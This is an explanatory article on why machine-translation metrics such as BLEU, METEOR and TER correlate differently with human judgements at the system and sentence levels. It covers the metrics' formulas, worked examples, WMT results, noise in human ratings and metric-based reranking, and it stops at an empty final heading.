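# Why system-level and sentence-level correlations between automatic metrics and human judgements can disagree

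## What is correlated with what: metrics, human scores and the two levels

Automatic evaluation metrics are programs that score the quality of machine-generated text, usually by comparing it with a version that a person wrote (the reference). Developers of machine translation and other text-generation systems rely on them because human evaluation is too slow and expensive to repeat after every change to a system. To test whether they can trust a metric, researchers run it on outputs that people have already scored and measure how closely the two sets of scores correlate, a process they call meta-evaluation.

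Researchers can measure how well a metric agrees with human raters over whole systems, each with one overall score, or over single outputs, called segments, which are usually sentences and sometimes paragraphs. The two levels often give different answers about the same metric. In *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested metrics on English talks translated into Chinese by four systems. A language model prompted to rate each translation agreed with human raters better than the trained metric COMETKiwi did on individual segments (a correlation of 0.475 against 0.364), but far worse on which systems were better (32.6% agreement against 89.1%). Four systems make only six pairs to compare, so adding one more could change the system-level result considerably. How the two levels can disagree depends on what the metric and human scores are, and on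 how researchers group them before correlating.

### How BLEU, METEOR and TER work

BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) is the best known of the older metrics. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) built it on n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, BLEU calculates the n-gram precision, pₙ, which is the fraction of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference. It counts a word at most as many times as the word occurs in the reference that uses it most. The output "the the the the the the the" therefore has a p₁ of 2/7 against the reference "The cat is on the mat". Without this limit, its p₁ would be 7/7.

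Precision alone would reward outputs that leave most of the sentence out. The two words "of the" have perfect precision against any reference that contains them. BLEU therefore multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP. The penalty is 1 (no reduction) when the output is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) when it is shorter, where c is the output's length and r the reference's. An output 10% too short loses about 10% of its score. The whole formula is:

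BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The fourth root of the product is a geometric mean, which Papineni and colleagues preferred to a plain average because precision falls roughly exponentially as n-grams get longer. The metric ranges from 0 to 1, and even good human translators score far below 1. On about 500 sentences, one translator scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two.

Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, wanted a metric that would give usable scores for single sentences. METEOR aligns the output with the reference so that each word has at most one partner on the other side. It pairs identical words first, then words with the same stem ("computers" and "computer"), then synonyms listed in the lexical database WordNet. Precision P is the share of output words that have a partner, and recall R is the share of reference words that have one. METEOR combines them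 with most of the weight on recall:

F = 10PR / (R + 9P)

METEOR accounts for word order with a penalty. It groups the matched words into as few chunks as possible, where a chunk is a run of words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts, and reduces F by the fraction 0.5 × (chunks / matched words)³. Suppose the output is "the president spoke to the audience" and the reference has an extra "then" after "president". All six output words match, in two chunks. P is 1, R is 6/7, F is 0.87, the penalty is about 0.02, and the final score is 0.85. Denkowski and Lavie (2011) describe a later version that also matches paraphrases, more precisely than earlier versions did, and distinguishes content words from function words.

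Translation Edit Rate (TER) counts errors, so a lower score is better. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, defined it as the smallest number of edits that turns the output into a reference, divided by the average length of the references. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word, or moves a run of words somewhere else. Every edit costs 1, however long the run or the distance. (Finding the true minimum is computationally intractable once moves are allowed, so the program searches greedily for good ones.)

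Their worked example is the output "This week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times". The reference begins "Saudi Arabia denied this week" and has "American" before the newspaper's name. Turning the output into the reference takes four edits (one move, two replacements and one insertion), which for a 13-word reference gives a TER of 31%. A human reader would find little wrong with the translation apart from the missing "American". Any metric that compares words with words commonly makes errors like this, and much of the dispute over the two levels is about how those errors affect a system's overall score.

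Researchers still use these old metrics. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026) used METEOR and four other automatic metrics to score how well 20 language models fill gaps in stories. They correlated those scores with quality ratings that came mostly from another language model, after checking a sample of 300 against human annotators.

### Corpus BLEU is not the average of sentence BLEU

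Papineni and colleagues compute a system's BLEU score by adding up the n-gram matches over the entire test set and dividing by the total number of n-grams, so the score is not the mean of the sentences' BLEU scores. The brevity penalty also uses total lengths, because computing it sentence by sentence would harshly punish small length deviations on short sentences.

Two ten-word outputs with no brevity penalty show the difference:

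| | 1-grams | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 8/10 | 4/9 | 1/8 | 0/7 | 0 |
| Sentence 2 | 9/10 | 7/9 | 5/8 | 3/7 | 0.66 |
| Both, counts added | 17/20 | 11/18 | 6/16 | 3/14 | 0.45 |

The mean of the two sentence scores is 0.33, but corpus BLEU is 0.45. Sentence 1 gets eight words out of ten right but has no matching run of four words, so its four-word precision is zero. BLEU multiplies the precisions together, so the sentence's score is also zero. Corpus BLEU adds the counts from both sentences first, which gives a four-word precision of 3/14.

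Papineni and colleagues recognised that a precision could be zero but judged that this "should be an extremely rare event in test corpora of reasonable size". It can happen on small test sets, according to *Meta-Evaluation of Translation Evaluation Methods* (2016), and it is very common on single sentences. This was one of Banerjee and Lavie's reasons for replacing BLEU.

The usual remedy is smoothing, which replaces the zero with a small number. SacreBLEU, a standard program for computing BLEU, uses exponential smoothing by default. The first n-gram length without a match counts as half a match, the next as a quarter, and so on. Sentence 1's 0/7 becomes 0.5/7, its score rises from 0 to 0.24, and the mean of the two sentences rises to 0.45, which by coincidence equals the corpus score to two decimals. Another common method adds one to both the matches and the totals for every n-gram length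 above a single word. It gives the two sentences 0.32 and 0.70, with a mean of 0.51. The choice of smoothing method therefore matters a lot for single-sentence scores, though it hardly affects the score of a large test set.

Sentence length is another reason why the two calculations part ways. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, work it out for a simplified BLEU with only one precision. If sentence i has mᵢ matches among wᵢ n-grams, the corpus score is Σmᵢ / Σwᵢ. This equals a weighted average of the sentence scores mᵢ/wᵢ, in which each sentence's weight is its share of the total length. The plain mean gives all sentences the same weight. A 40-word sentence therefore counts about four times as much as a ten-word sentence in corpus BLEU, and exactly as much in the mean. (Both sentences in the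 table have ten words, so length plays no part there. The whole gap comes from adding the counts before multiplying the precisions.)

Cavalin and colleagues also computed both versions for 492 sets of system outputs from the 2023 edition of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, whose shared tasks compare systems and metrics. They report a correlation of only 0.48 between the two versions, which is doubtful. Their third version was the average of corpus BLEU over 1,000 random resamples of each test set. This average should be close to corpus BLEU, but its mean is 0.43 where corpus BLEU's is 0.29, and the two correlate at only 0.53. They also report that corpus scores on large test sets behaved much like scores on a single sentence. This looks more like a computational error than a property of BLEU, though the algebra does not depend on the experiment.

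### Where the human scores come from

Human scoring methods have changed several times, so a correlation from 2005 and one from 2025 may be based on quite different kinds of human judgement. Papineni and colleagues had ten native speakers of English and ten of Chinese rate translations from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) traces the methods WMT used afterwards. In 2006 and 2007 its judges rated adequacy (whether the translation keeps the meaning) and fluency (whether it reads well). From 2008 they ranked competing translations of the same sentence, which took less effort and produced better agreement between judges.

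In 2017 direct assessment replaced ranking. Raters score each translation on a slider from 0 to 100. Some raters are stricter than others, so the organisers convert each rater's scores into deviations from that rater's own mean (Wei, 2019, *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics*). To get a reliable score for a single translation, they also average over many raters. They decide how many by first collecting about 100 ratings for each translation in a small set and checking how soon the average stabilises.

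Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the standard in WMT's metrics task since 2021, does away with the slider. A trained annotator marks every error and records its category and its severity, and a formula supplies the score:

MQM = −5 × (major errors) − 1 × (minor errors)

A flawless translation scores 0, and there is no lower limit. Because errors add up, the score also depends on length. Two copies of the same text score twice as badly as one, which is a problem when some segments are sentences and others are paragraphs.

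Kocmi and colleagues proposed Error Span Annotation (ESA) as a cheaper alternative to MQM. The annotator marks each error as major or minor, without assigning it a category, and then scores the segment from 0 to 100 while seeing the marked errors. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) attributes the time saved to leaving out the categories. In one of Kocmi and colleagues' examples, a system translated "entered" in "I've entered the burrata dimension" with the German verb for typing something in, and the annotator gave the translation 70.

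Even before any metric is involved, human raters who follow the same protocol can disagree widely about how bad an output is but agree about which system is better. When Kocmi and colleagues had a new team annotate English–German outputs with MQM, the new annotators marked 0.53 errors per segment, while WMT's own annotators had marked 3.37. The two campaigns still put 94.9% of the 78 pairs of systems in the same order.

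Kocmi and colleagues follow the usual practice of averaging a system's human segment scores to get one score for the system. BLEU computes its system-level score differently.

### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Three coefficients are in common use, and all of them run from −1 to 1. Given metric scores x and human scores z for the same items, with means x̄ and z̄, Pearson's r is:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(z − z̄) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(z − z̄)²]

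Pearson's r is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 when there is no linear trend. Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks instead of scores, so it depends only on the order of the scores and not on the distances between them. Kendall's τ is based on the number of pairs of items that the metric and humans put in the same order (C, for concordant) and the number they put in opposite orders (D, for discordant). When no scores are tied, τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

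Suppose people score four translations 1, 2, 3 and 4. A metric that gives them 1, 2, 3 and 10 ranks them in the same order, so Spearman and Kendall are both 1, but Pearson is 0.89 because the points don't lie on a straight line. A metric that gives them 1, 3, 2 and 4 reverses one of the six pairs, so Pearson and Spearman are both 0.8 and Kendall is 0.67.

Ties and outliers complicate these correlations. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) reports that, at the system level, WMT has moved from Pearson correlation towards counting correctly ordered pairs of systems.

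### Four ways of grouping the same scores

The choice of which scores to correlate matters more than the choice of coefficient. The scores can be arranged in a table with N rows, one for each system, and M columns, one for each source text, so that each cell holds the score of one output. One table holds the metric scores, with xᵢⱼ for system i on source j, and another holds the corresponding human scores, zᵢⱼ. Most tables have more columns than rows, with a few to a few dozen systems and tens to thousands of sources.

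*Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four ways to correlate two such tables. In the formulas below, "corr" stands for any of the three coefficients, its subscript shows what it runs over, and x̄ᵢ and z̄ᵢ are the means of row i.

| Correlation | Formula | What goes in |
|---|---|---|
| System-level | corrᵢ(x̄ᵢ, z̄ᵢ) | N system averages, once |
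| Pooled | corrᵢⱼ(xᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ) | all N × M outputs, once |
| Within-source | (1/M) Σⱼ corrᵢ(xᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ) | N outputs for one source, M times, then averaged |
| Within-system | (1/N) Σᵢ corrⱼ(xᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ) | M outputs of one system, N times, then averaged |

A high system-level correlation means the metric orders systems much as people do. A high within-source correlation means the metric tends to give higher scores to the better translations of the same text. A high within-system correlation means the metric separates one system's good outputs from its bad ones. The pooled correlation mixes these abilities, since one output can score higher than another because it comes from a better system, its source was easier, or both.

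BLEU and METEOR compute a system's score from counts over the whole test set, so this score replaces the row mean x̄ᵢ in the system-level formula. For these metrics, moving between the system and sentence levels changes both the grouping and the score itself.

A "sentence-level" or "segment-level" correlation may be pooled, within-source or within-system. Banerjee and Lavie reported a within-system correlation for METEOR, while Züfle and colleagues reported within-source correlations for the language model and COMETKiwi. WMT has mostly used the within-source kind, but switched to pooled in 2021 and reported all three in 2022, as Deutsch and colleagues recount. Terminology is also inconsistent. Deutsch and colleagues call the within-source correlation "group-by-item", while Gao and colleagues use "item level" for the within-system one. Gao and colleagues add that some studies never state which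 grouping they used, although the choice changes which metrics rank highest.

### Three systems and three sources

A small invented example shows how much the four correlations can differ. Each cell contains the human score followed by the metric's score.

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| System B | 1 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
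| System C | 2 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 4 / 2 | 3 / 3 |

The human and metric averages for the systems agree perfectly, so the system-level correlation is 1. Down each column, both scores rise by one from A to B and from B to C, so the within-source correlation is also 1. Along each row, the human scores rise while the metric's scores fall, so the within-system correlation is −1. The pooled correlation over all nine cells is 0. Pearson, Spearman and Kendall give the same four values.

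The metric misranks the sources by how well they were translated, but it ranks the three systems correctly on each source. For example, source 3 might be easy prose that all three systems translate well, but with a reference translation so free that correct outputs share few words with it. Source 1 might be a stock legal phrase where nearly every word matches the reference, but the one that doesn't reverses the meaning. The metric would then score source 3 too low and source 1 too high, but by the same amount for A, B and C, so the order of the systems wouldn't change.

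The pooled correlation is zero because two effects cancel. Each human score differs from the overall mean of 2 by the sum of a system part (−1, 0 or +1 for A, B and C) and a source part (−1, 0 or +1 for sources 1, 2 and 3). The metric's scores have the same system part but the opposite source part. In the numerator of Pearson's formula, the system parts contribute +6 and the source parts −6.

This balance depends on the systems in the table. If A, B and C were three points apart instead of one, and the metric's mistakes about the sources stayed the same, the pooled correlation would rise from 0 to 0.8, even though the metric would be no better at scoring sentences.

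The ecological fallacy is the error of inferring a correlation across individuals from a correlation across group averages. The sociologist William Robinson gave the classic demonstration in 1950, using figures from the 1930 US census. States with more foreign-born residents had higher literacy, although foreign-born people were less likely to be literate than the native-born. This happened because immigrants had tended to settle in states where literacy was high. In meta-evaluation, the systems are the groups and their outputs are the individuals. Wei notes, using BLEU as the example, that a high correlation over systems does not imply a high one over segments.

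Agreement with human scores on single outputs does not guarantee agreement on systems either. Imagine that a metric copies the human scores in the table exactly, except that it gives system A nine extra points in total. If it adds three points on every source, A's average rises from 1 to 4 and A moves from last place to first. Kendall's τ is then −0.33 both over the system averages and within sources. If it adds all nine points on source 3, A's average is again 4 and the system-level τ is again −0.33. But the metric still orders the systems perfectly on the other two sources, so the within-source correlation is 0.56. A very wrong score on one output can therefore leave a metric with a fairly good segment-level correlation and a poor system-level one, the pattern seen with the language model on the Chinese translations.

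## The view that sentence errors are noise that averages out

BLEU gives some good translations low scores and some bad translations high ones. Its designers, Papineni and colleagues, knew this but did not think it mattered much, because developers use a metric to find out whether a change has improved a system, and a system's score covers hundreds or thousands of sentences. The designers argued that "quantity leads to quality", meaning that errors on individual sentences average out over a test corpus, so BLEU does not need to match the human judgement of every sentence.

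Wei gives examples of such errors from Chinese–English translation at WMT 2017. One reference was "Lanzmann wrote", and the system left the name in Chinese characters. Raters scored the output far below average, but the verb and the full stop matched the reference, so its smoothed BLEU score was 0.71. Another output correctly described two people who met in a large group and got to know each other, but it scored 0.09 because it used different words from the reference. If such errors affect every system about equally often, they won't change which system has the higher average.

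Papineni and colleagues checked this on their own data, translations by three machine systems and two people. They split the 500-sentence test set into 20 blocks of 25 sentences and computed BLEU on each block. The scores varied from block to block, but the differences between translators ranked next to each other were still statistically significant. Across the five translators, BLEU's correlation was 0.99 with ratings by native English speakers and 0.96 with ratings by native Chinese speakers. This was an easy test because the human translators were far better than the machines.

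Some later researchers took the designers' intention as a reason not to look at single texts. Reiter and Belz, in *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics* (2009), tested BLEU and four other metrics on computer-generated weather forecasts. They correlated only the systems' overall scores, because BLEU and the summarisation metric ROUGE "are not intended to be meaningful for individual sentences". But a metric's intended use is not evidence that it works. The better argument for judging metrics by system is arithmetical.

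### How averaging raises a correlation

Suppose each system has a true quality q, with a variance of 1 across systems. The human score for one of its sentences is q + h, and the metric's score is q + m. Within every system, h and m each average zero and have a variance of 24 across sentences. Their covariance, c, is positive if the metric has some ability to tell a system's good sentences from its bad ones. The term h includes both real differences in translation quality between sentences and the raters' mistakes.

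Over all the sentences of all the systems, each set of scores has a variance of 1 + 24 = 25. The covariance between them is 1 + c, so the pooled correlation is:

(1 + c) / 25

Now average each system's scores over n sentences. The true quality q is the same in every sentence, so averaging leaves its variance at 1. The variance of h and of m falls to 24/n and their covariance to c/n, provided that they vary independently from one sentence to the next. The system-level correlation is therefore:

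(1 + c/n) / (1 + 24/n)

With c = 4, the pooled correlation is 5/25, or 0.20. For the same metric, systems and raters, the system-level correlation with 1,000 sentences per system is 1.004/1.024, or 0.98.

| Sentences per system | Correlation if c = 4 | Correlation if c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 200 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A test set of 50 sentences is too small for this metric. It gives only 0.73, and at that level the metric would still put quite a few pairs of systems in the wrong order. Reaching 0.9 takes 176 sentences.

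The last column is more surprising. The within-system correlation in this model is c/24, so a metric with c = 0 cannot separate one system's good sentences from its bad ones. Yet over 1,000 sentences it ranks systems about as well as the metric with c = 4. If the model is right, a poor sentence-level correlation is almost no help in predicting how well a metric will rank systems on a large test set.

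Real metrics can come fairly close to this. Wei sorted the Chinese–English outputs into bad, average and good thirds by human score, and found that sentence-level BLEU hardly distinguished the bad third from the average one. Only the good third stood out, because an output that matches the reference almost word for word is nearly always good. A better system produces more of these close matches, which raises its average BLEU score even if the scores for all its other sentences are unreliable.

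The number of sentences needed depends on how different the systems are. If the variance of q is 0.1 instead of 1, and c is still 4, the correlation over 1,000 sentences falls from 0.98 to 0.84, and over 50 sentences from 0.73 to 0.31. Someone comparing two versions of the same system therefore needs a much longer test set than someone comparing a good system with a bad one. But systems in a shared task usually translate the same sentences, and some sentences are harder for all of them. That part of the variation doesn't affect the systems' order, so averaging can work better in practice than expected from the formula.

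### The early record

Published correlations from the 2000s and 2010s mostly fit the model. In 2003, Coughlin found evidence supporting BLEU in 124 evaluations, according to the annotated bibliography *Correlation of Automatic and Manual Metrics*.

METEOR's 2005 results are a well-known example of the gap between system-level and sentence-level correlations. Banerjee and Lavie obtained a system-level correlation of 0.964 on translations from Chinese (seven systems, 920 sentences). The sentence-level correlation for Chinese, with the original human scores, was 0.331. People often compare 0.964 with 0.403 instead, which understates the gap. The 0.403 is the sentence-level correlation for translations from Arabic, with human scores that another group had normalised to reduce disagreement between judges.

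That is about what the model predicts. A within-system correlation of 0.33 corresponds to c = 8, so the system-level correlation over 920 sentences should be 0.98. BLEU's system-level correlation on the same data was only 0.817, although the model gives 0.97 even for c = 0. The difference could be chance, because with seven systems the 95% confidence interval around 0.817 runs from about 0.17 to 0.97.

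Reiter and Belz had the same difficulty with small numbers. They studied wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs, written by up to six programs and by professional forecasters. In their first experiment, all the programs expressed the same content, and nine experienced readers of such forecasts rated the texts for readability, clarity and general appropriateness. Across the five programs, these ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with BLEU and 0.84 with NIST, a variant of BLEU that gives rarer n-grams more weight. In the second experiment, the content also varied, and 14 new readers rated clarity and accuracy separately. BLEU's correlation was 0.58 with clarity and −0.28 with accuracy.

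Reiter and Belz point out that BLEU needs a large test set, but theirs contained 18 short forecasts in the first experiment and 14 in the second. The model with c = 4 gives a correlation of only 0.52 for 18 texts. They ruled out single texts because BLEU was not designed for them, but that reason also applies to sets as small as 14.

Correlating by system also leaves very few data points. Reiter and Belz found that readers' clarity and accuracy ratings had a correlation of 0.58 over the 196 individual ratings and 0.57 over the averages for the seven sources of text, but only the first was statistically significant. None of the correlations between metrics and readers' ratings would have been significant under a strict correction for the number of metrics tested.

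WMT's test sets are much larger, with about 3,000 sentences for most language pairs. *Results of the WMT13 Metrics Shared Task* (Macháček and Bojar, 2013) reports average system-level Spearman correlations for translation into English of 0.94 for METEOR and 0.87 to 0.88 for BLEU, depending on which program computed BLEU. It describes the segment-level correlations as "still rather poor".

For translation into English at WMT 2018, Wei gives BLEU's correlations with human judgements as above 0.9 by system and below 0.5 by segment. The detailed figures come from *Results of the WMT18 Metrics Shared Task* (Ma, Bojar and Graham, 2018). The segment-level column below is for a smoothed version of BLEU.

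| Into English from | Systems | By system (Pearson) | By segment (Kendall) | Pairs of outputs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 5 | 0.970 | 0.233 | 62% |
| German | 16 | 0.971 | 0.415 | 71% |
| Estonian | 14 | 0.986 | 0.285 | 64% |
| Finnish | 9 | 0.973 | 0.154 | 58% |
| Russian | 8 | 0.979 | 0.228 | 61% |
| Turkish | 5 | 0.657 | 0.145 | 57% |
| Chinese | 14 | 0.978 | 0.178 | 59% |

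Turkish is an exception to Wei's summary, which also compares two coefficients that run on different scales. For normally distributed scores, a Pearson correlation of r corresponds to a Kendall correlation of (2/π) × arcsin r, so a Kendall value of 0.415 is equivalent to a Pearson value of about 0.61. But Ma and colleagues made the segment-level test easier by using only pairs of translations whose human scores were more than 25 points apart on the 100-point scale. Getting 57% to 71% of such pairs right is not impressive when random guessing would get 50%. The gap between the levels is real, though its exact size means little.

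### Noise in the human scores

Some of the poor sentence-level agreement between metrics and human scores comes from rater error. No metric can predict a rater's random mistakes, so they lower the correlation even for a perfect metric.

Graham, Mathur and Baldwin (2015), in *Accurate Evaluation of Segment-level Machine Translation Metrics*, point to the low agreement between judges at WMT 2013. The usual measure is kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Depending on the language pair, it ranged from 0.075 to 0.324 among crowd workers and from 0.315 to 0.457 among machine translation researchers. WMT's judges ranked translations at the time, so they could prefer either of two translations or call a tie. If chance alone produces agreement a third of the time, a kappa of 0.075 means two judges agree on 38% of comparisons, and a kappa of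 0.324 means they agree on 55%.

In one case, judges compared the same two Czech–English translations 12 times. They favoured one translation four times and the other twice, and judged them tied six times. WMT ignored the ties, so a metric could agree with at most four of the remaining six judgements. Graham and colleagues calculated that contradictions like this limited segment-level scores to a maximum of between 0.87 and 0.92, depending on the language pair. The true limit must have been lower, because a pair that only one judge compared can't produce a contradiction, however careless the judge was.

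If the raters' errors are unrelated to the metric's, the observed correlation between metric and human scores is the metric's correlation with true quality multiplied by the human scores' correlation with true quality. Graham and colleagues set out to measure how well the human scores correlate with true quality, and then to improve that correlation.

Crowd workers in the 2015 study, hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, rated how well each translation expressed the meaning of the reference, a method that WMT later adopted as direct assessment. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues had encouraged this approach in *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2013), where they found that a continuous scale allowed new kinds of quality control, which raised kappa between raters by up to 0.144. In the 2015 study, each batch of 100 translations included some that the researchers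 had deliberately damaged and some that appeared twice, which exposed workers who were clicking at random.

To find out how many ratings a translation needs, they collected 40 ratings for each of 280 Spanish–English translations, and then did the whole thing again with a separate set of ratings. For this language pair they gathered about 64,000 ratings and used about 22,000 after quality control. They then compared averages of N ratings from one round with the full averages from the other:

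| Ratings averaged | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the other round | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

A single rating is a very poor guide to what raters think on average. A metric whose true correlation with quality is 0.50 would correlate at about 0.21 with single ratings (0.50 × 0.41) and at about 0.46 with averages of 15 ratings.

Graham and colleagues settled on at least 15 ratings per translation. They collected these ratings for 840 Spanish–English translations from WMT 2013 and recalculated the correlations of 11 metrics. Ten of the 11 correlations rose, and the researchers concluded that segment-level metrics were better than people had believed. On a smaller set of 630 translations from nine language pairs, METEOR's correlation was 0.44 and sentence-level BLEU's was 0.42.

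The ratings were certainly better, but the rise in the correlations is weak evidence that the metrics were. WMT had used a version of Kendall's coefficient and Graham and colleagues used Pearson's, which usually gives larger numbers. The last column below converts their figures with the formula for normally distributed scores:

| Metric (Spanish–English) | WMT 2013 (Kendall) | New ratings (Pearson) | New ratings, converted to Kendall |
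|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.324 | 0.484 | 0.32 |
| NLEPOR | 0.281 | 0.483 | 0.32 |
| Sentence-level BLEU | 0.266 | 0.465 | 0.31 |
| SimpBLEU-Recall | 0.388 | 0.444 | 0.29 |
| TerrorCat | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.20 |

On this scale METEOR's improvement disappears. Six of the 11 metrics do better with the new ratings and five do slightly or much worse. The conversion is rough. The new correlation also pooled translations of all the source sentences, whereas WMT had compared only translations of the same sentence, and it included translations of nearly equal quality that WMT had left out as ties. Because of these differences, these figures don't show how much the noise in WMT's judgements had lowered the metrics' correlations.

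Banerjee and Lavie made a cleaner comparison ten years earlier. They kept the metric, sentences, coefficient and grouping the same, and replaced the original human scores with normalised ones. METEOR's within-system correlation rose from 0.347 to 0.403 on the Arabic data and from 0.331 to 0.365 on the Chinese. Normalising corrects for strict and lenient judges but not for their other mistakes, so the full effect of human noise was probably larger.

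The variance model gives an idea of how much larger it could be. Suppose that 16 of the 24 units of variance in the human scores are rater error and the other 8 are real differences in quality between sentences. Averaging 15 ratings per sentence cuts the 16 units to about 1.07, so the total human variance falls from 25 to 10.07. With c = 4, the pooled correlation rises from 0.20 to 5/√(25 × 10.07) = 0.32, while the system-level correlation over 1,000 sentences rises only from 0.98 to 0.99. Noisy human scores therefore widen the gap between the levels, because they lower the sentence-level correlation much more than the system-level one.

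Noise in the human ratings explains only part of the disagreement between METEOR and those ratings, and the rest came from METEOR. METEOR's correlation with the averaged Spanish–English ratings was 0.484. Dividing by 0.91 to correct for the noise left in the averages gives about 0.53, so METEOR accounted for less than a third of the variation in quality between translations.

Good sentence-level ratings are also expensive. In 2018 WMT could not collect 15 ratings per translation, so Ma and colleagues instead compared pairs of translations with clearly different scores. That year's segment-level figures are therefore based on noisier human scores than Graham and colleagues recommend.

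### Errors that depend on the system

The averaging argument assumes that the errors h and m are independent of the system, so that they average zero for each system. If a metric over-rates one system's sentences by half a point on average, that system's score will be half a point too high no matter how long the test set is.

Reiter and Belz found an error of this kind in their first experiment. They had made their reference texts by asking three meteorologists to correct and improve the forecasters' original texts, so the references resembled the originals. BLEU gave the originals 0.95, far ahead of the best program's 0.69, but the expert readers ranked them third. When Reiter and Belz excluded the originals, BLEU's correlation with the experts rose from 0.46 to 0.70. Adding more forecasts with references written in the same way would not have corrected the error.

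Their second experiment used new references, which the meteorologists wrote directly from the weather data, but the metrics and readers disagreed again. One program filled in fixed phrases according to a simple flowchart. Readers rated it second of seven for accuracy, but all five metrics ranked it last. *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of NLG Systems* (Belz and Reiter, 2006), which reported the first experiment, had already concluded that the metrics favoured programs that always chose the most frequent wording.

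Human ratings can have the same problem. One expert in the first experiment gave an average score of 4.17, while the average across all experts was 3.06. This expert happened to rate four texts from one program and only one from its closest rival, which may have inflated the first program's average. Reiter and Belz fixed this in the second experiment by having every reader rate the same number of texts from each program. A generous reader then raises all the averages equally, so the error no longer depends on which program wrote the text.

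BLEU's result for Turkish at WMT 2018 is also hard to explain by sentence noise. The test set had about 3,000 sentences, for which the model predicts a correlation of 0.99, but BLEU's was 0.657. The human scores can't explain the gap, since NIST reached 0.970 against the same scores. There were only five systems, so over-rating one of them would be enough to lower the correlation this much.

The assumption is safest when the systems work in similar ways, because a metric is then likely to make similar mistakes about all of them. According to *Correlation of Automatic and Manual Metrics*, Akiba and colleagues found in 2003 that BLEU correlated strongly with human judgement only when the systems were of a similar type.

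## The view that the single sentence is the stricter and more useful test

Someone who relies on a single translation gains nothing when a metric's errors cancel out over 3,000 others. Many researchers therefore want metrics that are accurate on individual texts, and some consider the sentence-level correlation more relevant than the system-level one. Shimorina (2018), in *Human vs Automatic Metrics*, traces the argument to Kulesza and Shieber, who proposed a machine-learning approach to sentence-level evaluation in 2004. On this view, one score per system is too coarse for anyone who wants to know how good individual sentences are.

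Sentence-level evaluation is the stricter test in one sense. A metric that gave every sentence its human score would also give every system its human average, whereas a metric can rank systems perfectly and still score most sentences wrongly. But no metric matches the human score on every sentence, and a fairly high sentence-level correlation does not guarantee a good ranking of systems, as the example of the bonus for system A showed.

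### Uses that depend on the score of one text

Developers need sentence-level scores for error analysis. A system's average may show that a new version is worse than the old one, but not which outputs got worse or what is wrong with them. A metric that works on single texts lets developers go straight to the worst outputs. In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026) used a language model that marks the errors in each translation and then scores it. Of 5,000 translations by the team's previous system, 56.0% had at least one accuracy problem and 21.2% left something out or added something. The team made these errors a priority for the next version.

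Error analysis can tolerate some mistakes about single texts, though. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2026), a language model describes what is wrong with each output and then groups the descriptions into types of error. On about 300 outputs from 12 datasets, its descriptions matched those of human annotators only two times in three, yet its reports on error types resembled the ones people wrote. Counting errors by type combines judgements about many texts, as averaging does, so some of the mistakes may have cancelled out.

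Other systems use a metric while they translate. They generate several candidate translations of a sentence and output the one that the metric scores highest. Suppose the quality of the candidates for one source has a standard deviation of σ, and the metric's correlation with quality among those candidates is r. If both are normally distributed, choosing the best-scoring of K candidates improves quality on average by:

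gain = r × σ × E(K)

Here E(K) is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for ten candidates. A perfect metric would therefore gain 1.54 standard deviations over a random choice, and a metric with r = 0.3 would gain 0.46. The system-level correlation does not appear in the formula, so a metric could rank systems almost perfectly and still be useless for choosing among candidates if its within-source correlation were zero.

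The formula also shows that the metric can produce a worthwhile gain, here 0.46 standard deviations, even though many of its individual choices will be wrong. But the metric's own score rises by 1.54 of its standard deviations, however small r is, so the metric will exaggerate the improvement. Koehn, Lakougna and colleagues (2025) warned of this problem when they published a preliminary ranking of WMT 2025's translation systems. They thought the ranking might favour systems that had used automatic metrics to choose their outputs, because it relied on such metrics itself.

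Choosing between translations of the same text is hard for people too. The Hunyuan team asked ten professional annotators to score three translations of each of 217 Chinese or English texts. English translation experts revised these scores and averaged them to produce a gold standard. On average, an annotator preferred the same translation as the gold standard in only 54.7% of pairs, even though the annotator's own scores had contributed to it. Tied scores may have been counted as wrong, which would understate the annotators' agreement. The team's language-model judge reached 59.9%, better than seven of the ten annotators.

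Sun (2010), in *Mining the Correlation between Human and Automatic Evaluation at Sentence Level*, found that people sometimes considered two translations similar when their automatic scores were far apart, and sometimes saw a clear difference when the scores were close. The gap in scores needed before people agreed with the metric also varied between metrics.

### Detecting error-free translations

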